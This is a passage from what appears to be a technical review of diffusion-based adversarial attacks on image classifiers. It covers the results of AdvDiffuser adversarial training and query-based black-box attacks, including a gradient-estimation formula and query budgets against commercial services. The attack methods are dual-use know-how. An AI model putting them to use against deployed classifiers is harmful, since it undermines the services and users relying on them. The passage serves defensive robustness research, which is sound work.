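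None of the four networks had trained on the last four attacks. The JPEG attack perturbs an image's compressed form, ReColorAdv changes its colours, LPA limits the perceptual distance instead of the pixel distance, and StAdv moves pixels slightly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training with AdvDiffuser gives some robustness to attacks that the network has not seen. Averaged over these four attacks, the networks trained this way were 19% to 22% accurate, compared with 11% for the $\ell_2$ network. Most of this gain comes from LPA. With LPA excluded, only the network trained on images from scratch does clearly better than the $\ell_2$ network, at 20% compared with 15%.

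The gain also came with a large loss of accuracy elsewhere. Of the three networks, the one that did best on the unseen attacks was 29 points less accurate on ordinary images than the $\ell_2$ network, and all three were less accurate under the two conventional attacks. A network with the same architecture and no adversarial training reached 94.7% on ordinary images.

Wrong labels may contribute to the loss of accuracy. If the attack turns a cat into a dog, the network is trained on a picture of a dog labelled "cat". This is more likely with images generated from scratch, because no photograph fixes their content, and it might explain why the network trained on them did worst on ordinary images. Having people check the training images, or discarding those that several other classifiers assign to the adversarial class, would reduce the problem. Discarding images this way takes less work but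 would also remove some real adversarial examples that transfer.

The table doesn't include a network trained on unguided images from the same diffusion model. Other researchers had already found that ordinary generated images improve adversarial training, so the attack may not account for all of the improvement. The table also omits each trained network's accuracy under a new AdvDiffuser attack. Adversarial training quickly defended classifiers against the GAN search of Song and colleagues, and these results would show whether it also defends them against a diffusion-based attack.

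### Attacks without gradient access

Transfer helps an attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient, but some attackers can query the target directly. For example, the score-based attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues uses the target's output probabilities to estimate each step of AdvDiff-style guidance.

A common way to estimate a gradient from probabilities is to add small random changes to the image and see which of them raise the probability of the wrong label. With $n$ random directions $u_i$ and a small step $\delta$, the estimate is

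$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0 + \delta u_i) - \log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0)}{\delta}\,u_i.$$

For an image with $d$ values, the cosine of the angle between this estimate from $n$ queries and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n + d)}$, where 1 means a perfect estimate. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so 100 queries give a cosine of 0.02. If the attacker instead makes the random changes in a 32 × 32 latent with four values at each position, 100 queries give 0.15. Repeating them at each of 200 denoising steps takes 20,000 queries per image, which a commercial service might notice or charge for.

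Denoising should make a poor gradient estimate less harmful, because most of the error in $\hat g$ is random noise and later denoising steps remove much of it. Any part of $\hat g$ that changes an outline or a colour is more likely to remain. The estimate also approximates the gradient of the real target, whereas a surrogate provides the exact gradient of a different classifier.

A service that returns only a label reveals even less. Small changes to an image usually leave the label the same, so the formula above gives no useful information. An attacker can still learn from an image very close to the decision boundary, where small random changes often alter the label. The changes that alter it indicate the direction of the boundary, but finding such an image and staying near the boundary takes many queries.

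These attacks have to beat simpler methods. ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unguided images in the VENOM tests, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label could generate images without guidance and expect an error after about four queries. NatADiff's similar-label images, made with ResNet-50, fooled the other classifiers 64% of the time, although the attacker didn't query those classifiers while making the images. Both figures include images that people would not assign to the requested class. A fair comparison would count only images that people have confirmed belong to that class, and would report the number of queries for each. Query-based attacks have the most to offer an attacker who needs one particular wrong label out of 1,000, because unguided sampling would almost never produce it.
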